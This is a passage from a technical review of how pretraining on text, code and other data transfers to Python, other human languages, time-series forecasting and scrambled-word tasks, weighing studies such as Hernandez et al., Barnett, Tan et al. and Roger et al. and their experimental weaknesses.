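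A higher $\alpha$ means that the network needs some target data before it can make full use of its pretraining. Ten times more Python makes text pretraining worth 1.5 times as much, but the mixture only 1.25 times as much. The constant $k$ matters most when the network has trained on almost no Python. The mixture's $k$ is 11 times that of text, but its advantage shrinks to about 3.5-fold at a million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues had expected other programming languages to help more than this. The comparison may even overstate how much they help, because the collection of other code held 240 billion characters, ten times as many as the text corpus.

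These results suggest that the amount of Python a given amount of English text can replace grows with network size. In the worked example, pretraining on 24 billion characters of text helped as much as an extra 250 million characters of Python, a ratio of about 1%. For a network with a billion weights, the formula predicts a ratio of about 2.5%. The text is the same in both cases, so its volume can't explain the increase. Structure shared by English and Python could explain it, if larger networks learn more reusable computations from the same text.

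A weak baseline could also explain part of the increase. Hernandez and colleagues used training settings tuned for English, and on the smallest datasets training ended before the learning rate finished warming up. If this hurt large randomly initialized networks most, the fitted $\beta$ would be too high. The two fits have the same $\beta$, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that $\beta$ depends on the architecture and the target but not on the source. Two sources are weak evidence for that, and it can't be true for every source, since pretraining on Python itself would give a $\beta$ of zero.

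Later work on code also found that transfer depends on direction. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 64 billion tokens of one programming language, then compared repeating that data with adding 64 billion tokens of another language. For six of the seven languages tested, adding any other language helped more than repeating the data. Python was the exception, and adding most other languages gave it a slightly higher loss than repetition did. The paper's text and table disagree on some exact values, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

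### When pretraining hurts

With enough Python, the small pretrained networks did worse than random-start networks of the same size. They didn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times $D(N)$. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and compare the pretraining to a bad initialization from which the network struggles to recover. The formula can't describe ossification because it always gives a positive $D_T$.

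Ossification is hard to explain if pretraining is just extra data. Irrelevant data might not help, but they shouldn't leave a network permanently worse after plenty of training on the target. Ossification also shows that pretrained weights aren't always easier to train from. However, Hernandez and colleagues didn't test whether better training settings would let the networks recover, and the tuned replication of the frozen GPT-2 experiments showed how much the learning rate can exaggerate this kind of harm.

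With larger networks, the benefit disappears more often than not. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 159 gigabytes of Python to make Codex, an early code-writing model. To their surprise, starting from GPT-3 didn't improve the final result, though training converged faster. This fits the trend in the formula. For a network with 12 billion weights, extrapolating far beyond the fitted range gives a $D_T$ of about 13 billion characters, which would add only 8% to the Python they already had.

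Something similar happens between human languages. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared networks trained on one language, starting either from random weights or from a multilingual model. The networks that started from the multilingual model were ahead at first, but those that started from random weights overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, even though the comparison doesn't count the multilingual model's own training.

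### The transfer gap

Hernandez and colleagues didn't vary the amount of pretraining, so their formula can't show what unlimited text would achieve. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took 15 checkpoints from the pretraining of one language model with 2.8 billion weights and fine-tuned each on 10 to 1,100 tokens of new data. Barnett fitted the resulting loss with

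$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E,$$

where $p$ is the number of pretraining steps and $f$ is the number of fine-tuning tokens. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unrelated to the ones in the earlier formula. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited target data.

As $p$ grows, the term $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks to zero and the loss approaches $G f^{-\beta} + E$. Barnett calls $G$ the transfer gap. It sets the size of $G f^{-\beta}$, the loss that only target data can remove. The last column below gives this loss at 1,000 fine-tuning tokens.

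| Fine-tuning data | $G$ | $\beta$ | $E$ | Loss only target data can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.57 | 0.123 | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.126 | 1.37 | 0.55 |
| Company emails | 0.60 | 0.159 | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 0.228 | 2.68 | 0.11 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.059 | 1.76 | 0.11 |

The encyclopedia has the largest gap. Its entries are biographies of invented people, so web text can teach a network how biographies are written but not facts about these people, such as their birth dates. Based on the fitted constants, unlimited further pretraining after the final checkpoint would lower the loss at 1,000 tokens by only about 0.02. Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens of the encyclopedia lowers the loss by 0.37.

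A positive gap is incompatible with treating pretraining data as discounted target data. Suppose each pretraining step were worth $c$ target tokens. The loss would then be

$$L = B\,(f + c\,p)^{-\beta} + E,$$

for some constant $B$. With enough pretraining this falls all the way to $E$, even if $c$ is one in a million. A network could learn the invented tutor's birthday from a sufficiently large pile of unrelated web pages. If $G$ is above zero, the loss levels off higher than $E$, and no exchange rate can reproduce that. This rules out the simplest extra-data account, but it doesn't favour shared structure over an easier start, because either would leave facts that only the target data contain.

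The evidence for the gap is weaker than the small standard errors suggest. All five formulas in Barnett's published comparison include a gap, so it didn't test whether a formula without one predicts as well. A version without $E$ did predict as well, so the data don't clearly separate the two kinds of remaining loss. For the mathematics papers, the confidence interval for the gap reaches zero. The size of the gap is also a poor guide to distance. The cat genome has a small gap, which Barnett attributes to DNA having little structure for any network to learn. The emails were in the pretraining corpus, yet their gap is larger than that of the mathematics papers, which appeared afterwards.

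Barnett's formula also disagrees with the one that Hernandez and colleagues fitted. If two networks have had different amounts of pretraining, $p_1$ and $p_2$, setting their losses equal gives

$$\frac{f_1}{f_2} = \left(\frac{G + A\,p_1^{-\alpha}}{G + A\,p_2^{-\alpha}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain the amount of fine-tuning data, so a given increase in pretraining multiplies that data by the same factor, however much of it there is. In the earlier formula, from Hernandez and colleagues, the multiplier falls from 670 to 39 as the Python grows from 300,000 to 10 million characters. The two formulas can't both be right over a wide range of fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues measured the multiplier against networks actually trained from random starts, and used far more fine-tuning data, so their formula is the better guide for anyone with more than a few pages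 of target data.

#### Newer scaling laws

Some recent formulas still use discounted data. Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments on human languages and fitted an effective amount of data that, apart from a correction for repeated text, is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D_t + \sum_i \tau_i D_i + \tau_{\text{other}} D_{\text{other}}.$$

The formula counts each token of the target language as one and each token of another language $i$ as $\tau_i$. With separate weights for the three languages that appeared most often alongside the target, the formula explained 82% of the variation in loss on mixtures it hadn't been fitted to, compared with 64% when it counted only target tokens. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) lists a similar weighted sum of general and target tokens among its baselines.

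Discounting can therefore predict loss well when a network learns several languages at once and has some data in each. But it implies that if English has any positive weight, enough English text would teach a network perfect Swahili, which is implausible. The weights also depend on the direction of transfer. Longpre and colleagues found no overall correlation between how much one language helps another and how much the other helps in return.

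*PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws* (2025) considers formulas for predicting the loss when models pretrained on English and Arabic are adapted to French. In one, longer pretraining lowers the loss by an amount that doesn't depend on how much French follows. In another, it changes how quickly the loss falls with each additional token of French. Neither formula treats the English and Arabic data as equivalent to extra French data, and the first includes a term that only French data can reduce, much like Barnett's gap.

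### How much Python the text already held

Text pretraining may have helped with Python partly because the text contained Python. Before any fine-tuning, the larger text-trained networks of Hernandez and colleagues predicted Python about as well as networks trained from scratch on 70 million characters of it, which is 0.3% of the size of the text corpus. They didn't measure how much Python the corpus held, but they added a known 0.3% and pretrained again. If the corpus already held 0.3% and that Python explained all the transfer, the effective amount of Python should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, and they concluded that most of the transfer came from the text itself.

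This rules out the simplest version of overlap, but a smaller amount of hidden Python could still explain the result. Let $h$ be the hidden Python as a percentage of the corpus, and let each character of it be worth $m$ characters of Python studied alone. The two measurements then give

$$m h = 0.3, \qquad m(h + 0.3) = 4.5 \times 0.3 = 1.35,$$

so $m = 3.5$ and $h \approx 0.086$. About 20 million characters of Python scattered through the corpus would be enough to produce the whole effect. Text would still contribute in this case, because something has to make each character of Python worth 3.5, but it would do so by helping the network learn from Python and not by replacing it. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) builds this kind of interaction into its formula, in which the right pair of domains multiplies the effective number of tokens.

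A hidden share of 0.086% is quite plausible for web text. In the 24-trillion-token web corpus described in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a strict filter selected 145 billion tokens related to code (0.6%), and a looser one selected 564 billion (2.4%). Those figures cover all programming languages and include tutorials and documentation, and the corpus is much newer than the one Hernandez and colleagues used. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) notes that some code probably remains even in C4, a widely used web corpus whose cleaning rules were partly designed to exclude it.

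Python files also contain English in their comments, documentation and function names, and the test loss is an average over all of the text. If a network predicts the English in comments well, the lower loss counts as transfer to Python, even if the network has learned nothing about the code itself. Reporting the loss separately for comments, names and the rest of the code would show how much this matters.

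A modest amount of code in pretraining seems to help models a lot in writing programs that work. Chen and colleagues tested models on 164 small programming problems. GPT-Neo, whose pretraining data were 8% GitHub code, solved 6.4% of them with one attempt per problem, while GPT models of similar size, with no deliberate training on code, solved almost none. These results don't contradict the transfer that Hernandez and colleagues measured, because the models differed in other ways and one wrong character can make a program fail even if the model's loss on it is low.

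In *Code Llama* (2023), overlap between the pretraining data and the new task could account for part of the benefit. The model started from Llama 2, which had already been trained on 80 billion tokens of code, and was trained on 500 billion more tokens, 85% of them code. It needed 240 billion fewer of these tokens to reach the final loss of an identical network trained on the same data from random weights. About 200 billion of the tokens saved would have been code. If each token of code in Llama 2's pretraining replaced one of these, it would account for 40% of them. If code in a large text corpus can replace several times its own volume, as the Python experiment suggests, it could account for all of them.

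### Foreign text in "English" corpora

Researchers have studied overlap more thoroughly for human languages. Models trained on supposedly English-only text often do surprisingly well in other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over six English pretraining corpora and found between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens in each. These were tiny shares of the text, and all non-English languages together made up 0.78% of the training data for RoBERTa, one of the models they tested.

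They then tested the models on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on in about 50 languages. For the two sizes of RoBERTa, with frozen weights, the correlations between accuracy in a language and the amount of that language in the training data were 0.59 and 0.67. Grammatical similarity to English predicted accuracy less well. For T5, the correlation with the amount of data was only 0.13, partly because its vocabulary can't represent some scripts. Overlap is therefore a likely cause of some of the transfer, but widely used languages also differ from rare ones in other ways. Blevins and Zettlemoyer say a direct test would require retraining the models on text verified to be English, which they consider nearly impossible at this scale.

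de Souza, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-lingual Transfer in Bytes*, reached a different conclusion using the measure that Hernandez and colleagues introduced. They pretrained small networks on English, Russian or Chinese, fine-tuned them on six million bytes of another language, and calculated $D_T$. For Finnish, English was worth 77 megabytes, Russian 51 and Chinese 50. Across all the languages, $D_T$ had a correlation of only 0.19 with the share of the target language in the source corpus. They attribute most of the transfer to representations that don't depend on any particular language.

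In Spanish, de Souza and colleagues found that pretraining on Portuguese helped as much as 164 megabytes of extra Spanish text. The figure was 121 megabytes for English, 68 for Russian and 50 for Chinese. They suggest that roughly half of the transfer might be common to all languages, with the rest reflecting closeness to Spanish.

The common part could also come from an easier start to training. Each update used about half a million bytes, so ten passes through six million bytes is only about 115 updates. If the random-start networks had the same ten passes, they were barely trained, and a larger dataset gave them more updates as well as more data. $D_T$ would then partly measure training speed, which forecasting researchers measure more directly by applying the same idea to training steps. Pretraining on something other than language would help separate the two, and de Souza and colleagues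 propose artificial languages for a related purpose.

### What filtering can test

Filtering experiments show that some tasks depend much more than others on training data that closely resembles them. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on English together with French, German or Spanish. They then removed every document that mixed the two languages, about 2% of the corpus, and trained new networks from scratch. The average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only the documents that contained translations, about a seventh of those removed, raised it to 20.2. But scores on reasoning and language understanding changed by at most 4%.

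A filter can also miss enough to change the result. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medicine out of a web corpus. When they removed whole documents, their largest network predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered network trained with a thirtieth of the computation. When they hid individual tokens, which also caught medical passages inside other documents, the fraction was one seven-thousandth. A network can evidently learn a lot from short passages that a document filter misses. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this effect, because a network that never has to predict medical words during training will give them low probabilities, whatever else it has learned.

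The filtering test for Python outlined earlier could use the same method as Rathi and Radford, whose classifier labels each token in its context. A similar classifier could find short code snippets inside ordinary web pages. If 20 million hidden characters produced the whole effect, $D_T$ for a network with little fine-tuning data should fall almost to zero as the filter gets stricter. If most of the benefit comes from the prose, $D_T$ should level off well above zero. Removing the other programming languages as well would show whether the remaining benefit comes from English or from those languages.

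## Language models retrained to forecast time series

A record of hourly electricity use contains no English, unlike a Python file, so shared vocabulary can't explain any benefit text pretraining brings to forecasting it. But forecasting resembles language modelling in form, since both predict what comes next from what came before. For this reason, researchers have built many forecasters around GPT-2 and LLaMA, though they still disagree about whether the language model helps.

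Most of these forecasting models split a series into patches of consecutive readings and treat each patch as a token, with new input and output layers around the language model. The usual error measures are mean absolute error and mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily.

### Removing the language model

*Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) examined the components of three popular forecasters. OneFitsAll uses GPT-2 in nearly the same way as the frozen design for bits, images and proteins. Time-LLM keeps LLaMA completely frozen and uses attention to match each patch to word embeddings. CALF trains LoRA corrections to GPT-2 and also trains the model's outputs to resemble those of a second, frozen copy that receives word-like inputs.

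For each forecaster they built three simpler versions. The first removed the language model, so the patches went straight to the output layer. The other two replaced it with a single attention layer or a single transformer layer, trained from random weights. Testing on thirteen datasets, including road traffic, flu cases and exchange rates, with two error measures gave 26 comparisons per forecaster. The last column below compares the original only with the first version.

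| Forecaster | Original best of the four versions | Original against no language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 0 of 26 | 9 better, 16 worse, 1 tied |
| CALF | 4 of 26 | 7 better, 18 worse, 1 tied |
| OneFitsAll | 7 of 26 | 11 better, 13 worse, 2 tied |

Tan and colleagues instead report the middle column as 26, 22 and 19 wins for the simpler versions. That makes the language models look worse than they are, because each original competed against three simpler versions. If all four versions were equally good, the original would win about 6.5 of 26 comparisons, and OneFitsAll won 7. So its language model seems to have made no difference, while CALF's may have made its forecasts slightly worse.

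Chance can't explain why Time-LLM won none of the 26 comparisons, but a weak reproduction might. On several datasets, the reproduction had higher errors than Time-LLM's developers had published. On the eight datasets with published scores, those scores would have won 9 of 16 comparisons. They may reflect more favourable settings, so this doesn't show that LLaMA helps, but the 26-to-0 result probably overstates the case against it. That case is much stronger on computation. Time-LLM has 6.6 billion weights and took 3,003 minutes to train on one weather dataset, while the simpler versions took about two minutes.

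Removing the language model tests whether a large transformer is worth including, but not whether text pretraining improves it. Tan and colleagues therefore also gave CALF's GPT-2 random weights and compared it with the pretrained version on eight datasets. When they trained the language model, the pretrained version had lower error in 7 of 16 comparisons and the random one in 9. When they left it frozen, the pretrained version had lower error in 14 of 16, though by about 3% at most. The two trained versions aren't perfectly matched, because they describe training the random network from scratch but training only LoRA corrections to the pretrained one.

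Pretraining should help most when data for the target task are scarce. With a tenth of the training data, Time-LLM did about as well as its version without a language model, and CALF did worse than its simpler versions in 12 of 14 comparisons. At least in these designs, there was hardly any transfer, which counts equally against every explanation of it.

Tan and colleagues also shuffled the input readings. On an hourly dataset from electricity transformers, a complete shuffle raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and that of its simpler versions by 50% to 56%. Order therefore mattered to all of them, and the language model made no special use of it. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, wrongly reports that shuffling barely changed the predictions. It concludes, more reasonably, that the study is decisive for the three designs tested but leaves open whether the result extends to other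 forecasters built on language models.

### Training on many datasets at once

The flu dataset has only 966 weekly readings, and the other tests also trained and tested models on the same datasets. Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that such tests can't show language models' strengths. They collected 62 datasets with more than 8 billion observations and trained each model on 55 of them together. They tested each model on unused parts of 10 of those datasets and on the 7 left out of training. Each forecast used the previous 512 readings to predict the next 96 to 720.

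The experiments used GPT-2 in two designs. In the frozen design, an attention step first matches the patches to word embeddings, and GPT-2's weights stay fixed. In the trained design, training updates all of GPT-2's weights. Each design has a version with text-trained weights, one with random weights and one without GPT-2. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over datasets.

| Design | Test datasets | Text-trained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 | No GPT-2 |
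|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 10 familiar | 0.471 | 0.575 | 0.493 |
| Frozen | 7 new | 0.524 | 0.820 | 0.761 |
| Trained | 10 familiar | 0.491 | 0.543 | 0.577 |
| Trained | 7 new | 0.548 | 0.609 | 0.694 |

In the frozen design, text-trained weights beat random ones on all 17 datasets by this measure, and on 16 by absolute error. But the frozen random network is a very poor baseline, since it did worse than the model without GPT-2 on 15 of the 17 datasets, and on all 17 by absolute error. Fixed random layers seem to scramble information the input layer has already extracted, so any weights that scramble it less will look good by comparison. The text-trained version beat the model without GPT-2 on 12 of the 17 datasets.

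In the trained design, text-trained weights also beat random ones on 12 of 17 datasets. If both were equally likely to win on each dataset, the text-trained weights would still win on 12 or more about 7% of the time, which is not very unusual. A randomly initialized GPT-2 beat using no GPT-2 on 15 of 17, so much of the benefit comes from adding a trainable transformer. This is much like the CALF result, where pretraining also appeared to help far more when the weights were frozen than when they were trained.

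The average gains on new datasets depend heavily on one or two datasets. In the trained design, a wind-power dataset accounts for 85% of the text-trained model's lead over the randomly initialized model. In the frozen design, that dataset and one of share prices account for 94% of the text-trained model's lead over the version without GPT-2. Qiu and colleagues used one random seed and one learning rate throughout, so the randomly initialized model may not have been trained at its best learning rate.

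In one study, text-trained weights helped most on series whose distribution drifts over time, and the pattern held on artificial series with controlled drift. The researchers also trained a router that sent each patch either through GPT-2 or around it. On the new datasets, the router sent 65% to 84% of patches through a frozen text-trained GPT-2 but only 14% to 26% through a frozen, randomly initialized one. When GPT-2's weights could also be updated, the ranges were 69% to 83% for the text-trained model and 58% to 85% for the randomly initialized one. The router apparently bypassed randomly initialized layers mainly when they were frozen.

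### Forecasting with a written description

These models also take text as input, which makes the results hard to interpret as evidence of general structure. Each input includes a prompt that describes the dataset and gives the lowest, highest and median values of the current window. The prompt for the solar dataset describes the series as solar power production recorded at 10-minute intervals. A network that can interpret English could infer that output falls to zero at night and that the daily cycle lasts 144 readings. Its forecasts would then improve because it had learned what the words mean, even if nothing it had learned about processing prose helped it process numbers.

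A frozen GPT-2 with random weights can't extract meaning from the dataset description. If its weights are trainable, it can learn what words mean only from the descriptions of its training datasets, which may not include the words used to describe a new one. The version without GPT-2 can't process the prompt. In every comparison, the text-trained version therefore has an advantage that may come from the description rather than the time series. This advantage should be largest on new datasets, which is where the gains were largest.

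Qiu and colleagues measured how much the text-trained models depend on their prompts.

| Design | Test datasets | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | familiar | 0.471 | 0.488 |
| Frozen | new | 0.524 | 0.673 |
| Trained | familiar | 0.491 | 0.511 |
| Trained | new | 0.548 | 0.626 |

Without prompts, the frozen model was barely better on familiar datasets than the model with no GPT-2, with an error of 0.488 against 0.493. On new datasets it kept a little over a third of its lead, which is some evidence of a benefit beyond reading the prompts. Removing the prompts raised the trained model's error on new datasets to 0.626, above the random GPT-2's 0.609, but the random network still had its prompts, so this comparison is unfair to pretraining. A fair comparison would use a random GPT-2 without prompts. Swapping the descriptions between datasets would also be a useful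 test, since it would make the text misleading without changing the amount.

The dispute continued through 2026. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) reports that on chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly, text-trained GPT-2 layers generally forecast better than a randomly initialized transformer of the same depth and width. Larger language models were not consistently better in that study, nor were newer models when Qiu and colleagues used them in place of GPT-2. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), calls the evidence mixed. It recommends comparisons that keep the datasets, tuning budgets, random seeds and the rest of the forecasting system the same, and that report the uncertainty of each paired difference.

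### How far random weights go by themselves

Random networks can extract a lot of information from time series, even though the frozen random GPT-2 did badly. In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) tested seven networks that others had pretrained on time series rather than text. They froze each network, passed labelled recordings through it, and trained simple classifiers on its output. They did the same with five randomly initialized versions of each architecture.

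The pretrained networks averaged 68.9% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for the randomly initialized ones. Across 183 pairings of a network with a dataset, pretraining helped in 127 and hurt in 53. After a correction for testing seven networks, only NuTime had a statistically significant advantage, at 5.2 percentage points. The effect varied widely between datasets. For MOMENT-Small, pretraining raised accuracy from 52.5% to 74.0% on one dataset and lowered it from 48.8% to 27.0% on another. On the datasets that all the methods completed, the best pretrained network averaged 73.1%, while ROCKET, a much simpler method that uses random filters, averaged 75.4%.

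So even pretraining on the right kind of data can add only a few points to the architecture's score with random weights. A good score from a language model on time series is therefore almost no evidence that text pretraining helped, and a small gain from text needn't mean that text is a poor source. These results are for classification with frozen weights, so they can't be compared directly with forecasting errors. The difference in task may also explain why random layers did so much better here than in the frozen forecaster. A classifier needs only some feature that separates the classes, while a forecaster has to recover actual values from the random layers' output.

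### A head start that random weights make up

Roger and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a 28-layer language model, on GiftEval, a large collection of time series. The input was 512 binned readings with no written descriptions, so the model's ability to understand text can't explain their results. They scored forecasts with a measure that covers the whole predicted distribution; lower scores are better.

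They expressed the head start as a ratio of training steps. If the pretrained network reaches a given error after 100 steps and the random-start network reaches it after 680, the ratio is 6.8. They gave this ratio the same name and symbol as the effective-data measure from the Python experiments, although that measure is an amount of extra data. The table gives the ratio for four choices of which weights to train, always relative to a random-start network trained in full. The last two columns give errors after 128 steps for forecasts one reading ahead, with the same weights trained in both networks.

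| Weights trained | Step ratio | Error, pretrained | Error, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.8 | 49.5 | 151.8 |
| LoRA in the attention parts | 5.2 | 20.1 | 154.5 |
| LoRA, input and output layers | 3.4 | 22.5 | 50.7 |
| Input and output layers only | 2.3 | 59.6 | 111.6 |

The gaps at step 128 are large, but none of these networks could forecast well yet. ARIMA, a traditional statistical method, had an error of 11.9 on the same test. For forecasts 64 readings ahead, the early advantage from pretraining also depended on which weights were trained. When only the input and output layers were trained, the pretrained network had an error of 141.5 and the randomly initialized one had an error of 141.3.

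By step 4,096, the text-trained and random starts had reached similar errors under all four choices, even when the random network's body stayed frozen, so a text-trained body can't have been essential to reach that accuracy. The training schedule may also have contributed to the early gap. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 3% of training, which is 300 steps in a run of 10,000. The random network's error began to fall between steps 64 and 256, and its internal representation of a sine wave changed abruptly around step 300. A random start that needs large updates would look slow under this schedule, regardless of what learned computations it lacked.

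The lasting gap that Riachi and colleagues reported was with T5. Their random-start networks levelled off early, while the pretrained ones kept improving until training ended. The result held for three model sizes and three ways of turning readings into tokens, each with three random seeds. They also tried 72 combinations of training settings on the middle-sized model, a more thorough search than in most studies in this field, and pretraining gave lower errors with most of them. However, they report only the individual curves and averages over the settings, and don't compare the two starts at their best settings.

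Two other details suggest that their gap comes partly from a problem with the random start. Their larger random-start networks did worse than the smaller ones, so they may have been hard to train. A version of T5 trained further to follow instructions also forecast worse than plain T5, and at first worse than random weights. It is better at language tasks than plain T5, but that evidently didn't make it a better start. They also cite *Chronos* (2024), which trained T5 on binned readings too, as an example of limited gains from language weights. So the lasting gap may not hold even for T5 in general.

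### Gradients that agree from the first step

To explain the head start, Roger and colleagues measured whether different series would change the weights in similar directions. They took $N = 32$ series that they had kept out of training and computed the gradient $g_i$ of the loss for each one. They then averaged the cosine of the angle between every pair:

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(g_i, g_j).$$

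A value of 1 means all the series would change the weights in the same direction, so a step that improves one forecast should improve the others. A value near zero means the directions are unrelated. The pretrained network had high agreement from the first step, and its error fell immediately. In the random network, agreement stayed near zero until the error began to fall.

Gradients from different time series may align because the pretrained network already represents trends and cycles, so a single adjustment makes those representations usable for many series. But the gradients might also align because every series needs the same simple correction. Before fine-tuning, the network's output scores suit words, and they have to change to suit numbers. That shared change can align the gradients strongly even if the network doesn't represent trends.

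Text pretraining doesn't always produce high gradient agreement either. Takagi found that gradients conflicted more in GPT-2 than in a random network when both were trained on robot control. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of the network's representations from that of its starting statistics. A direct test would be to measure agreement in a network that starts with the same statistics but without the representations. If agreement were also high there from the first step, it would be weak evidence of what the network had learned from text.

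### Turning Wikipedia text into time series

In their most unusual experiment, they looked for time series inside a language model that had never been trained to forecast. They passed 1,920 Wikipedia passages, each 512 tokens long, through the frozen network. At every token, they combined the vectors from all 28 layers, 28,672 numbers in all, into one number with a single set of learned coefficients. Each passage became a series of 512 numbers.

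No passage has a correct series to match, so at each training step they drew 128 candidates from a bank of 10,000 real series, found the one closest to each output, and adjusted the coefficients to move the output towards it. A penalty discouraged the outputs from all having the same rhythm. After training, they counted how many of the real series were the nearest match to at least one passage.

The outputs matched 686 distinct series with text-trained weights and real text, 54 with random weights and real text, and 4 with text-trained weights and random tokens. Roger and colleagues conclude that realistic and varied series require both the trained weights and meaningful text.

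The figure of 54 is doubtful, because their appendix compares the 200 best distinct matches for the same random weights. That comparison is more informative than the counts anyway, since it measures quality at equal variety. All the series have mean zero and variance one, so the mean squared error between two of them is

$$1 + 1 - 2r = 2(1-r),$$

where $r$ is their correlation. For the 200 best matches, the error was 0.441 with text-trained weights and 0.971 with random ones, corresponding to average correlations of about 0.78 and 0.51. The trained weights clearly produce better matches. But 0.51 also shows how easy it is to find a fairly similar series in a bank of 10,000, so resemblance alone isn't strong evidence.

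The experiment also never gives the network a time series. An article changes topic gradually, so the activation along a direction that represents, say, how technical the prose is will rise and fall over the passage much as a real series does. Random tokens have no topic, which would explain why the trained weights produced almost no variety from them. The probe shows that the network represents gradual changes in text, but not that it can use the same directions to track a temperature. A useful baseline would apply the same kind of linear map to the averaged word embeddings of neighbouring tokens, to show how much of the result needs a transformer.

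They also tested whether these text-derived series could forecast real ones. For each of 500 real series, they found the passage whose first half matched best and used its second half as the forecast. The mean squared error was 1.91, compared with 2.27 for repeating the last observed value, but the passages did better on only 37% of the series. Repeating the last value is a weak baseline, because when a series varies randomly around a fixed level, it has about twice the squared error of repeating the average.

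Better evidence of a shared computation comes from erasing parts of a network whose body was left unchanged after text pretraining, with only new input and output layers trained for forecasting. Erasing one attention head and the feedforward part of the same early layer raised the loss by 15.5 on periodic series and by 2.4 on series without a cycle. Erasing five such parts also made the original model worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and many of the worst-affected passages contained lists or repeated phrasing. Roger and colleagues call this preliminary, partly because some of those passages had no obvious repetition. The new layers had also learned to work with this particular body, so erasing parts of it could do some damage regardless of what the body had learned from text. Training the same layers around a frozen random body and then erasing parts of it would show how much.

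### A first phase without language

Roger and colleagues propose a geometric explanation in which text pretraining arranges the network's internal vectors in a way that already suits time series, so fine-tuning only has to align the new data with that arrangement. This combines two of the explanations. They claim that the network already has usable directions for cycles and trends, which is a form of shared structure. They also claim that gradients agree from the first step, so training progresses immediately, but this easier start could occur without any useful directions.

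The disappearance of the head start is consistent with both explanations. On artificial waves, the middle layers of the two trained networks had very similar representations, scoring between 0.855 and 0.988 on a scale where 1 means identical apart from rotation and scaling. This similarity would be expected if the randomly initialized network had learned during training what the other already had from language pretraining. But two networks trained on the same series might become similar anyway.

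Changing the data in the first phase would separate the explanations better. One could pretrain three copies of the same architecture for equal lengths, one on ordinary text, one on a random Markov chain and one on independent random tokens, then fine-tune them all on the same time series. Pretraining on random tokens should give most of the saving in steps if the saving comes from an easier start, but little of it if the network needs computations learned in pretraining. Riachi and colleagues propose a related control, keeping the total amount of training data the same, because their pretrained networks had seen more data.

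The closest evidence comes from networks trained on photographs. *VisionTS* (2024) draws a time series as an image, then forecasts by completing the image with a network trained to fill in missing parts of photographs. The network produces usable forecasts without any training on time series. A second image-completion network did about as well as Moirai, a forecaster pretrained on time series. Pretraining on photographs, like pretraining on language, can therefore help with forecasting. But this result can't show where Qwen3's initial advantage came from, because these networks differ from Qwen3 in architecture as well as training data, and drawing a series as an image turns forecasting into the task they were trained on.

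## Scrambled words, music, brackets and cellular automata as training data

Most of the experiments so far trained a network on text and varied the target task. Researchers can also pretrain a network on data with a chosen structure and no words, then measure how well it learns a human language. If shared structure explains transfer, the gain should depend on the structure of the data, and random tokens should help little, even though they matched Wikipedia as preparation for robot control.

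### English with the words swapped

In *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, Wu, Liu and Potts (2021) removed the shared vocabulary by replacing every word in a dataset with a fixed substitute from the same dataset. For example, "the worst titles in recent cinematic history" became "a engaging semi is everyone dull dark". This preserves word order and repetition, but a network has to learn that "engaging", which replaces "worst", now marks a bad review.

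They fine-tuned BERT, a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden English words, on scrambled examples and tested it on examples scrambled the same way. The scrambling replaced the original words with either words of similar frequency or random words. The last column below shows an LSTM trained from random weights on the frequency-matched version. Scores are out of 100.

| Task | BERT, normal English | BERT, similar frequency | BERT, random substitutes | LSTM, similar frequency |
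|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review: good, bad or neutral | 71 | 65 | 64 | 58 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 91 | 84 | 82 | 71 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 91 | 82 | 79 | 61 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 86 | 82 | 78 | 69 |
| Label each word's part of speech | 97 | 86 | 81 | 79 |
| Label names of people and places | 95 | 74 | 72 | 60 |

On the four classification tasks, frequency-matched scrambling lowered BERT's scores by only four to nine points. BERT still did better than an LSTM that was given normal English and started with pretrained word vectors. On the two labelling tasks, BERT's scores fell by 11 and 21 points.

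BERT's lead over the LSTM could come from its architecture, so Wu and colleagues also trained BERT from random weights on the scrambled data. The pretrained version did better on classification at every depth they tried, but the two were nearly equal on labelling, so there was hardly any transfer there. They suggest that labelling depends more on the identity of each word. The labelling datasets were also small, with about 13,000 sentences each, but BERT lost only four points on the task of spotting sentences with the same meaning, which had just 3,700 examples.

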